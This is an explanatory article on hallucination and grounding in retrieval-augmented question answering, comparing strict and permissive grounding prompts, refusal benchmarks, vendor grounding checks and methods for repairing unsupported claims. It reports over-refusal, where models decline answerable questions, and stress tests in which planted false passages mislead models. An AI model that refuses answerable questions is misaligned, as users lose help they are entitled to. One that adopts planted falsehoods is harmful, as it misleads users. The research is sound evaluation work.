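- **Grounded refusal** averages two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the rest.
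- **Answer correctness** measures how many of the expected claims an answer contains, counting only claims that the documents support. It balances the average over the questions the model answered against the average over all answerable questions.
- **Citation quality** is the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall.

On ASQA, a model that refuses every question scores 26.3 on grounded refusal, and one that answers every question scores 39.2. The metric weights refusing and answering equally, which implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A developer who worries more about wrong answers than about refusals might prefer different weights.

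Their training method, Trust-Align, teaches a model from pairs of good and bad responses. The researchers combined about 10,000 questions with different sets of documents, so that only some versions were answerable. They collected bad responses in which a model refused needlessly, answered without evidence, got claims wrong or cited poorly, and kept 19,000 pairs. They then trained small open models on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely.

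After training with Trust-Align, Llama 3 8B answered 56.4% of the ASQA questions, and its grounded refusal score rose from 28.6 to 65.5. Its overall Trust-Score was 69.2, close to GPT-4's 69.7. Without refusals in the training data, the model answered every question. But training didn't make the model more useful in every respect. A rival method that answered 99% of ASQA questions scored 62.3 for answer correctness, against 53.9 for Trust-Align, though Song and colleagues argue that this score favours models that rarely refuse. On the ELI5 question set, the trained model answered 15.5% of questions, although 20.7% were answerable.

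Adding refusals to training data does not always work. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. In a fifth of them, chosen because the context was insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training, the model's refusal rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and it gave more wrong answers.

Current large models have the opposite problem from Llama 3 8B. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed every passage containing the answer from an index, then let models search it. They also tested a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling the model to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence. The table averages the results over two sets of questions. The remaining cases ended without an answer.

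| Model | Refused | Correct from memory | Wrong or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no rule | 1.6% | 31.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with rule | 14.0% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no rule | 1.2% | 41.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with rule | 20.7% | 25.6% | 47.3% |

The rule did not reduce either model's accuracy on answerable questions, so it no longer caused blanket refusal. The models still answered most unanswerable questions. For Opus, the rule removed about four correct answers for every wrong one, so by the scoring above it helped only if an error was at least four times as bad as a correct answer was good. For Sonnet, it removed about two wrong answers for every correct one. The wrong answers may be somewhat overcounted because the study scored answers by matching text.

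Chandradevan and colleagues also had the search tool itself report that it had found nothing reliable. This raised refusals from 24.4% to 83.7% on average for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only about two percentage points for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Those results assume a tool that always detects when its search has failed. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive real detector, a language model judging each passage, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions but also blocked 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. Other verifiers make the opposite error and accept incomplete evidence.

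Questions with several steps are even harder. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 889 questions that contained a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or had no known answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, responded correctly to 42.9%, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. The prompt did not mention refusing and thinking modes were off, so the models could probably do better.

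Searching made correct refusals less common for nine of the ten models, perhaps because finding the early links in a chain encourages a model to complete it. When models did decline, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time, so acting on the problem may be harder for them than recognising it. The benchmark contains no answerable questions, so it does not show how often the same models refuse needlessly.

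### Partial answers and clarifying questions

An advisor without source B can give a partial answer instead of guessing or refusing. It can tell the carer, "You give enough care. Your earnings are £10 over the limit before deductions, so the result depends on whether your pension contributions count." Every part of this reply follows from A, C and the carer's figures. GOV.UK Chat's designers ask for partial answers like this.

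The decision rule can include partial answers. If a well-supported partial answer is worth v, where v is between 0 and 1, the advisor should give a full answer only when p(1 + c) − c is greater than v, which means p must exceed (c + v)/(1 + c). This threshold rises with the value of the partial answer. When c is 4, it is 80% if a partial answer is worth nothing and 90% if it is worth half as much as a full one.

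Scoring methods differ in whether they encourage this. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking for clarification. Trust-Score treats a question as answerable if the documents support even one of the expected claims, so refusing it altogether loses points. HopRefusalBench accepts a clarifying question or a suitably qualified answer as correct.

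Models seldom respond in these ways when a question is incomplete. All ten models tested on HopRefusalBench did worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, one of the benchmark's three kinds, and handled only 1.2% to 11.6% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 89.5% of them as if nothing were missing. Xie and colleagues suggest that such questions lead a model to assume a likely meaning and carry on.

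Asking the user helps only if the user has the missing information. The carer is unlikely to know whether pension contributions are deductible, so the advisor should search again for that rule. If the question is ambiguous, answering each version may be quicker than asking. In an example from Joren and colleagues, someone asks what sport Mia plays. The documents describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, so the advisor can report both sports.

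A clarifying question also takes up the user's time, so the advisor should ask one only if the reply could change the answer. Suppose the advisor has all three sources but the carer has not mentioned a pension. If the carer earns £210, the advisor should ask whether they pay at least £20 a week into one, which would bring their countable earnings down to the limit. If the carer earns £150, the advisor does not need to ask, because their earnings are already below the limit.

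## Strict and permissive instructions compared

The cleanest way to test a grounding rule is to give the same model the same question and passages twice, changing only the rule. Most experiments also change the answer format or use a score that treats a refusal as an error, so their results offer little evidence about a trade-off between hallucination and usefulness until those effects are separated out.

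### Fabrication

Strict rules clearly reduce answers from memory when the passages don't contain what the user needs. The small test of unanswerable questions by Levy and colleagues suggested this. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* found a similar effect with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 125 questions about facts from the database Wikidata. When the facts in the prompt belonged to a different question, the models scored an F1 of 0.231 under a permissive prompt and 0.005 under a strict one. The paper attributes the lower score to the models declining to answer.

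That drop counts the right answers that the strict rule removed but not the inventions, because an invention and a refusal both score about zero. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a contest entry, gives some evidence on unsupported answers. Its original prompt told models to answer strictly from the documents. A revised version encouraged the most helpful answer possible and preferred partial information to a refusal. On 96 test conversations, the revision lowered the combined score by 10.9 percentage points, mainly because the models stopped declining unanswerable questions. Partial answers are often better than refusals, but a general instruction to be helpful seems to make models answer even when the documents support no part of the answer.

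The same instruction can also have very different effects. Do Rosario and colleagues tested products from Google and OpenAI that had the same instruction to decline. When the documents lacked the answer, Google's product still answered 53 of 54 times, while OpenAI's answered only 12 times. A developer therefore can't assume that a strict prompt will make an advisor decline when its sources lack the answer.

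Much less is known about fabrication when the evidence is complete. Bal and Puhan found uniformly high faithfulness under a grounding prompt, but did not compare it with a permissive one. Any such comparison would also have to account for answer length. When Levy and colleagues had a model answer 50 questions in one short sentence, in a neutral style or in detail, the short answers had higher faithfulness scores, but only because they contained fewer claims to check.

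### Usefulness in the facet-level study

The April 2026 study *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* appears to show directly that strictness makes answers less useful. It used 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, and had four steps:

1. Split each question into facets, which are smaller questions that a model can answer separately.
2. Retrieve five passages for each facet.
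3. Have a model answer each facet in three modes: strict, permissive, and without passages.
4. Have the same model combine its facet answers into a final answer.

The study scored final answers by F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The table gives results for complex medical questions and the hardest HotpotQA questions.

| Model | Medical: strict | Medical: permissive | Medical: no passages | HotpotQA: strict | HotpotQA: permissive | HotpotQA: no passages |
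|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

Permissive prompts scored higher than strict ones for every model. Strict prompts scored lower than prompts with no passages. The gap between strict and permissive prompts was two to three points wider on complex medical questions than on simple factual ones, which is consistent with strictness doing more harm when an answer has several parts.

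But the scores can't show whether strict answers were worse or only rarer. A refusal scores zero. If a strict model refuses a share *s* of the questions and answers the rest as well as a permissive one does, then:

strict F1 = (1 − s) × permissive F1

For Gemini on complex medical questions, *s* would be 1 − 0.176/0.357, or 51%. Refusing half the questions would therefore explain the whole gap, even if no answer became worse. Whether those refusals were a loss depends on how many of the permissive answers were right and how much harm the wrong ones could do.

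In one of the study's examples, the question asks for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, and the reference answer is "Serb". GPT-4o mini refused under the strict prompt and answered "Bosnian" under the permissive one. Both replies scored zero, although only the second would mislead a reader.

Word overlap also penalises long answers. Another question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The answer "Billy Vessels" scored 1.00, while a two-sentence answer that correctly named him scored 0.16. The model gave the short answer without passages and the long one in permissive mode, so style could account for some of the score differences between modes.

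The same example shows a flaw in the facets. For HotpotQA, the researchers made them from the sentences that contain the solution, so one facet of the football question, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", contains the answer. A model that may use its memory can confirm the name, whereas a strict model must refuse unless a passage supports it. This probably raises the permissive and no-passage scores.

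The study also doesn't show that retrieval did harm when strict answers scored below answers without passages, because that comparison removes both the passages and the strict rule. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* at first drew a similar conclusion from the same kind of comparison, then retracted it. On four-step questions, F1 was 0.338 lower when the model had the right facts and a strict prompt than when it answered freely from memory. When the strict prompt was used in both conditions, the facts raised F1 by 0.147, although with only 12 such questions the rise could be due to chance.

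### Was the evidence neglected?

The facet-level study also sorts every facet into one of five categories by comparing the three modes. The shares below are averages over the three models.

| Category | What happens | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and the strict model refuses | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on the topic but do not support the answer, or contradict it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
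| Overridden | The search finds relevant passages; the strict mode fails, but the permissive or no-passage mode succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The model fails without passages but succeeds in strict mode | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

The study concludes that models ignore good evidence and rely on memory four to seven times as often as the search fails. It therefore attributes hallucination mainly to how models write the answer.

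The "overridden" category doesn't establish that. Suppose a strict advisor refuses to tell the carer how pension contributions count, and a permissive one correctly answers that half of them are deductible. There are at least two explanations:

- **The passages lacked the rule.** The strict refusal was right, and the permissive advisor remembered the rule correctly.
- **The passages contained the rule.** The strict advisor refused a question it could have answered, and the permissive advisor may have read the answer in the passage.

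The strict advisor did not use its memory in the first case and was too cautious in the second. Neither is an example of neglected evidence, in which the passage contains the rule but the advisor gives a different one from memory.

The study's example of overridden evidence, the football question, fits the first explanation. The best passages for the two facets had similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.77, which the study treats as strong retrieval. But on a scale from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (entailment), the highest support any passage gave the permissive answers was 0.00 for the first facet and 0.10 for the second. The study also describes the evidence for the second facet as insufficient. By these scores, the strict model was right to refuse.

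Other cases are probably over-refusals. Among overridden facets, the support scores for the permissive answers cluster at both ends of the scale. Where a passage strongly supports the permissive answer, a strict model could have given the same answer. Without the size of each cluster, we can't tell how much of the 28.4% comes from justified refusals and how much from needless ones.

The labels also depend heavily on the model. The study classes 20.6% of medical facets as retrieval failures for Gemini, but only 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama. All three models received the same passages, because the search used only the fixed facets, so the category must reflect more than what the search found.

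### Correctness when the right facts are present

None of this settles whether a strict instruction makes answers less correct when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* tried to measure this but could not. Its strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while its permissive prompt left the format open. The scoring program looked for that line and, if it was missing, tried to extract the answer from the rest of the text. Strictness appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when this fallback was on and to raise it by 0.039 when it was off. Both results were statistically significant, so collecting more data would not resolve the conflict.

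The same data show a larger gap between the two rules on longer questions, but this is weak evidence for the trade-off. With correct facts in the prompt, answers under the two rules scored almost the same on questions of one or two steps, but strict answers scored 0.133 lower on three-step questions and 0.199 lower on four-step ones. The longer questions came from a different dataset, in which the supplied facts contained the answer to only 16 of 43 questions, and a strict model should refuse the rest. Only eight three-step questions had an answer that a model could reach from the supplied facts. On those, the gap was 0.114, which could be chance. The problem with the scoring program also affects these figures.

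*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because its two prompts use the same answer format and differ only in which source they tell the model to trust. It covers fifteen systems: seven commercial models, four small open models and four agents trained to search. When the retrieved passages were accurate, the choice of prompt made almost no difference to average accuracy.

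| Systems (TriviaQA questions) | Correct, strict | Correct, permissive | Misled, strict | Misled, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | 90.2% | 90.3% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Small open models | 79.0% | 78.5% | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Search agents | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Individual models' accuracy changed by a few points in either direction, with no consistent pattern. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.6 was 2.5 points less accurate and Kimi-K3 was 3.4 points more accurate. The averages were also close on HotpotQA's multi-step questions, where the strict prompt lowered the commercial models' accuracy by 0.8 points and raised the small open models' accuracy by 1.0.

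This is the best evidence that strict instructions need not make answers less correct when the passages are good. However, one passage supported the right answer in each case, so the questions may have required little synthesis. The strict prompt also told models to answer, without the option to refuse that strict grounding normally includes, so the result does not show whether strictness causes over-refusal.

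### When a passage is wrong

The last two columns of the table come from the main experiment in *RAG-Stress*, which tested the effect of a false statement in a passage. The researchers first asked each model every question without passages. They then changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. In a made-up example, "The Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge" becomes "The Aster Institute was founded in Southbridge".

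The misleading rate measures how often the altered statement replaces a correct answer. If K is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without passages, then:

misleading rate = (questions in K on which the model gives the planted answer and not the right one) / (all questions in K)

Restricting the count to K excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. In one case, Llama 3 8B answered *Tomb Raider* both from memory and with the original passage. When the altered passage named *Uncharted*, the model kept its answer under the permissive prompt and switched under the strict one.

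The misleading rate, averaged over the fifteen systems, was higher under the strict prompt than under the permissive one by 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues note that the direction of this effect is unsurprising. Their strict prompt told models to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer even if the documents seemed mistaken. Their permissive prompt told models to prefer their own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

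A model that followed the strict prompt perfectly would always adopt the planted answer. The average system adopted it on 30% to 37% of the questions under that prompt, depending on the dataset, and on about 20% under the permissive one, so the instruction changed roughly one answer in eight. Under either prompt, a model's answer evidently depends on both the passage and what the model learned in training, and the wording only changes how much each one counts.

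The gap held up in several checks. Two rewordings of the prompts gave similar results. Human reviewers found 88.1% of 1,000 altered passages sound in every respect, and counting only those passages raised the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points. All fifteen systems were also misled more often under the strict prompt on medical exam questions, in both English and Chinese. For the commercial models, the English rates were 24.0% under the strict prompt and 11.1% under the permissive one.

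These errors reduced correctness, but the strict rule almost certainly increased faithfulness on these questions, because the planted answer agrees with the passage.

How much this matters depends on how often the documents are wrong on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly. If that happens on 1% of questions, a 12-point rise in the misleading rate adds about one error per 830 questions (0.01 × 0.12). If it happens on 10%, as it might in a collection full of outdated pages, the same rise adds about one error per 83.

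### What strictness protects

A developer has to weigh these errors against the cases in which the passages are right and the model's memory is wrong or empty, such as questions about an employer's own sick-pay policy or a benefit rate that changed last week. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* shows that the advantage of a permissive rule can almost disappear when models cannot answer from memory. When the prompt contained the wrong facts, models under the permissive prompt scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer from memory and 0.006 on those they could not.

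Models may also be more likely to answer without enough evidence when the facts are familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real facts with matching documents about invented ones. Models seemed slightly more likely to answer despite insufficient evidence when the facts were real, but the difference was not statistically significant. A test on public knowledge could therefore make a permissive advisor look more useful than it would be on an organisation's private documents.

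Retrieved evidence often corrects a model. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models of that period 1,294 questions, each with one document that was either accurate or altered. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models followed the document in 79% to 90% of cases. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, but it changed its answer to the correct 30 mg when given a document with that figure.

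The same tendency to accept a document can do harm. When the altered document gave 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated that figure, but it went back to 20 mg when the document gave an implausible 300 mg. Across all questions where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%.

These corrections don't show that a strict rule is necessary, because Wu and colleagues obtained them with an ordinary retrieval prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules in a separate test of two small models on 500 questions. The test recorded harm on questions a model had answered correctly from memory, and corrections on questions it had answered incorrectly.

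| Model | Adopts a planted error: strict | Adopts a planted error: permissive | Corrected by an accurate passage: strict | Corrected by an accurate passage: permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 50.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.8% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 72.9% |

The strict rule made both models adopt more errors. Accurate passages corrected their mistakes about equally well under either rule, and the small differences could be due to chance.

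A strict rule might still increase corrections slightly, by too little for this test to detect. Suppose the rule raises the correction rate by *g* and the misleading rate by *h*. Let *r* be the share of questions on which only the passage is right, and *w* the share on which only the model's memory is right. The rule changes overall accuracy by r × g − w × h. For Qwen3 8B, the data are compatible with a *g* of at most about 1.8 points, and *h* was 9.7 points. Even with that *g*, the strict rule would raise accuracy only if *r* were more than five times *w*. A well-kept collection of obscure benefit rules could easily meet that condition, but a test on general knowledge probably would not.

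Strictness also makes answers traceable, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* distinguishes "hard" grounding, which requires evidence for each claim, from softer methods that only discourage unsupported claims, and credits the hard form with making answers easier to audit. If an advisor tells the carer that the earnings limit is £190 because an old page gives that figure, staff can find the page and correct it for everyone. They can't do this when the error comes from the model's memory, and the next user may get a different error.

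### Faithfulness when sources must be combined

In these experiments, strict instructions make answers less correct when passages are missing or wrong. The experiments do not show that strictness also reduces faithfulness, which is the most surprising claim in the case for a trade-off. None of them scores the faithfulness of whole answers under both strict and permissive instructions on questions that need several sources.

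The facet-level study has the closest design, but it reports support scores only for permissive answers and checks each answer against one passage at a time. Its final step also uses a list of facet answers instead of the passages, so a strict model never has to combine passages retrieved for different facets, which is where the carer's advisor might go wrong.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* measures a kind of faithfulness, the share of cited facts that were in the prompt. In one experiment, requiring models to list their evidence before answering raised faithfulness by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021, so better citations did not produce better reasoning. Both changes are small, and they come from the order of the answer rather than a stricter instruction.

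Any test of a grounding rule would also have to separate the rule's effect from the ordinary difficulty of combining facts. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced key facts in documents with other values so that a model could not recall the answer from memory. On the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9% when it had to pick one fact out of distracting documents and 85.3% when it had to gather several. Qwen3-235B scored 78.3% on gathering facts with its thinking mode on and 66.4% with it off. A 12-point difference like this could easily hide the effect of a grounding rule or be mistaken for it.

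The benchmark's reasoning questions raise another difficulty. One asks what it costs to borrow books from Harvard, but the document gives only the fee for Ivy League universities. To give the expected answer, a model must know that Harvard belongs to the Ivy League. If no passage states this, a strictly grounded model should refuse, but the benchmark would mark the refusal wrong. Tan and colleagues recognise a related problem: the models that follow instructions best are likely to refuse most on tests that instruct them to say if they cannot answer.

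A direct test would give the same model sources A, B and C under three rules. The first would be only "use the passages", the second would also let the model combine them and do arithmetic, and the third would allow outside knowledge. The answers would share one format, and a verifier would check them against all the passages together and count refusals separately. If strictness reduces faithfulness, the first rule should produce more false verdicts on the carer's claim, not just more refusals and lists of conditions. The final prompt in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* resembles the second rule, since it requires strict grounding and also has the model combine pieces of several documents into one answer.

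## Filters, thresholds and repairs: how developers tune a running system

Besides adding a grounding instruction, developers can, without retraining the model, change how many passages it reads, how closely a passage must match the question, whether claims need citations, how confident a verifier must be to accept a claim, and what happens to claims that fail. Most of these settings reduce hallucination by removing passages or claims, so they can also remove information the user needs.

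### Before the model answers

Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service for building advisors on an organisation's own documents, has a setting for most of these choices. The service is nearing retirement, but its settings are typical.

| Setting | Values | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 3, 5 (default), 10 or 20 | Raise it if answers miss important context |
| Strictness, or how similar to the question a passage must be | 1 to 5 (default 3) | Lower it if answers omit relevant information; raise it if irrelevant passages distract the model |
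| Maximum passage size | 1,024 tokens by default | Reduce it if the advisor refuses answerable questions; increase it if answers give some details but miss others |
| Limit responses to your data | On (default) or off | Turn it off to let the model add its own knowledge |

The first and third settings together determine how much the model reads. Five passages of 1,024 tokens and twenty of 256 both come to 5,120 tokens, but the twenty smaller ones can cover more pages. That should help the carer, whose three rules are on different pages, though smaller passages are more likely to separate a rule from its exceptions.

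Extra passages bring diminishing returns. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a test in which GPT-4 answered 500 questions from search results. An answer counted as correct only if every statement in it was right. Going from 1 to 5 results raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, while going from 10 to 15 raised it by 2.0 points.

Strictness is riskier for questions that need synthesis, because a high setting could drop a linking passage such as source B.

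When an advisor wrongly replies that the requested information isn't in the documents, Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* recommends first checking whether the right passages reached the model. If they did, the developer should try a stronger model or a different prompt, and if not, lower the strictness or retrieve more passages. Changing the passage size comes later, because it means indexing every document again. Microsoft also warns that limiting responses to the data is not a "hard switch", so the model may still answer questions on other subjects.

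A more thorough search may avoid the trade-off. Microsoft offers a choice of effort levels in the search system behind the service's recommended replacement. The "minimal" level runs the user's question as written, while the default, "low", first has a language model split the question into smaller queries. A query about deductions could find source B without letting in more irrelevant text.

Prompt wording can restrict inference without the developer intending it. Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* includes a sample prompt for Dialogflow CX, a tool for building chatbots. The prompt instructs the model to use the sources' exact words if possible and to copy all numbers exactly. This should prevent misquoted prices, but it would also stop the advisor from telling the carer that they earn £195 after deductions, because no source contains that figure. A developer who wants controlled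 inference would need to add an exception for arithmetic.

Developers can also require a citation for every claim. They still need a separate check that compares each claim with its cited source, because in *HalluHard* citations to real sources often failed to support the claims.

### What the vendors' numbers mean

The three large cloud companies all sell such checks. AWS describes its version in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft in *Groundedness detection*, and Google Cloud in *Check grounding with RAG*. The checks' scores look alike but measure different things.

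| Control | What it reports | What happens to an answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | One score for grounding and one for relevance, each with a minimum that the developer sets from 0 to 0.99 | The user sees a message written by the developer, or the answer goes through and only the developer sees the result |
| Azure groundedness detection | A yes/no result and the share of the text that is ungrounded | The system blocks the answer, marks the ungrounded text or, in a preview feature, corrects it |
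| Google's grounding check | A support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that the sources support | The developer's own software decides |
| Dialogflow CX | One of five confidence levels, from very low to very high | The chatbot does not return the answer |
| Google's customer-service agents | A groundedness score, with a minimum from 1 to 5 | The user sees relevant extracts from the sources |

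A Bedrock minimum of 0.7 blocks any answer that scores lower on either measure. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the claims are supported or that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. Nor does a threshold carry over between the Classic and Standard versions of the check. Classic lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. Standard allows for reasoning, and AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for that version. Both versions read all the supplied sources together, but Classic might still block the carer's correct "yes" because no source states it. Classic is the default, and a developer who updates a Standard check without naming the version switches it back to Classic.

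Google's check treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as unsupported. In one example, the source text names Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*. An answer that correctly names the director but lists the stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet scores 0.54, because one of its two sentences fails. By the same reasoning, a four-sentence answer in which only the verdict is unsupported would score about 0.75 and pass a minimum of 0.7, even though the verdict is the most important part. Google Cloud also offers a score for each claim, which would reveal the unsupported verdict. The check has a separate citation threshold, 0.6 by default, and raising it gives fewer but stronger citations.

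What users see after an answer fails the check matters as much as the cut-off. When Azure blocks an answer, the developer's software receives a code showing that Microsoft's filter acted, and the developer must decide what to tell the user. In Microsoft's "annotate" mode, the software instead receives the answer and the position of the ungrounded text, which it could highlight. Google Cloud's customer-service agents replace a failed answer with extracts, so the carer might at least see the rules. If only one sentence in the answer was bad, a fixed apology is less useful to the user than either the highlighted answer or the extracts.

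Automatic correction keeps more of an answer but can introduce new errors. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source gives a rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024", so the correction feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction has replaced a true answer with a false one. The correction also omits the date, so the source doesn't fully support the new answer.

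### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a failed claim

When a verifier rejects a claim, a system can delete it, replace it with source text or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, Leiden University, August 2026) compared the three methods on answers from RAGTruth.

A small model trained to detect hallucinations flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. RAGTruth's human annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with unsupported text, so the system never repaired them.

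Software then split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The verifier, an open-weight model called Qwen2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50 went to repair. One of them was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible sentence but not the arrest date. The three methods treated the claim as follows:

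- Deletion removed it, including the supported half.
- Source substitution put in "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Each replacement had to pass a second check by the verifier and contain no number, date or name missing from the source. The rule against new numbers, like Google's sample prompt, would exclude £195 from the carer's answer. If a rewrite failed, the system tried text from the source instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

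Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content. The last three rows show how many percentage points the share of answers they flagged fell by.

| | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
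| Fall according to Qwen2.5-32B | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Fall according to Gemma 2 27B | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, although the gap between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance for Llama. Deletion removed the most unsupported content, partly because it removed the most text. If errors were independent and all answers were of average length, deleting the same number of claims at random would lower Qwen's rate by about 12 points. The actual drop was more than three times as large, so the verifier was finding real problems.

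The judges disagreed about how many problems remained. After deletion, Qwen2.5-32B still flagged about 54% of answers, Llama 65% and Gemma 95%. Qwen had also been the verifier, so it was flagging answers after accepting every claim left in them. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before any repair, the judges flagged between 74% and 98% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. The ranking of the methods is therefore much more reliable than any of the percentages.

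The verifier also flagged too many supported claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotators' marks, and 1,206 of these overlapped with text marked as unsupported. The table shows what different thresholds would do. The last three columns give the total penalty if missing an unsupported claim counts 3, 8 or 12 times as much as flagging a supported one.

| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught | Missed | Supported claims flagged | Cost at 3 | Cost at 8 | Cost at 12 |
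|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 254 | 1,098 | **1,860** | 3,130 | 4,146 |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 171 | 1,549 | 2,062 | **2,917** | 3,601 |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 108 | 2,217 | 2,541 | 3,081 | **3,513** |

At the study's threshold of 0.50, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were supported, according to the annotators. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 catches 83 more unsupported claims and flags 451 more supported ones, or about five for each extra catch. Raising it again to 0.90 flags more than ten supported claims for each extra catch. Of these three thresholds, 0.50 is the best choice only if missing an unsupported claim is roughly five to eleven times as bad as flagging a supported one.

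The right threshold also depends on the repair method and the task. Deletion loses any supported claims that the verifier flags, whereas rewriting can keep their content, so a system that rewrites can use a higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier sent 49.6% of claims in question-answering responses to repair, compared with 34.3% in summaries.

These false alarms affected sound answers. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators found no fault, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text on average. Some of those edits may have corrected errors that the annotators missed.

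The study did not measure completeness, helpfulness or fluency, so it can't show which method serves readers best. The amount of text kept is a poor stand-in for these qualities. In one restaurant description, source substitution replaced a claim about the ambience with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence counted as kept text, although the point about the ambience was lost.

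An older comparison in Huang's survey measured whether repairs preserved meaning. Two editing systems, EFEC and RARR, revised the same drafts using the same evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the score for how well sources supported the text by 12.9 points, but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%. EFEC would rank higher on a hallucination score alone, but most developers would presumably prefer RARR.

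Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. Suppose an advisor tells the carer, "The limit is £200 after deductions. You earn £210. £15 of your pension contribution comes off." If the verifier wrongly rejects the last sentence, the other two are still true, but the carer will probably conclude that they earn too much. A repaired answer therefore needs to be checked as a whole, including for whether it still answers the question.

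### A guaranteed error rate

A developer can use conformal filtering to calculate a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, instead of picking one by judgement. Huang describes the method as splitting a draft into claims, scoring each one's reliability, and removing the least reliable. The threshold comes from a calibration set of answers whose claims people or a trusted verifier have labelled.

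Suppose the developer wants at most a share α of answers to contain an unsupported claim. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the n calibration answers, find the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or use 0 if it has none. Keeping only claims above that score would leave the answer free of unsupported claims.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
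3. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above q.

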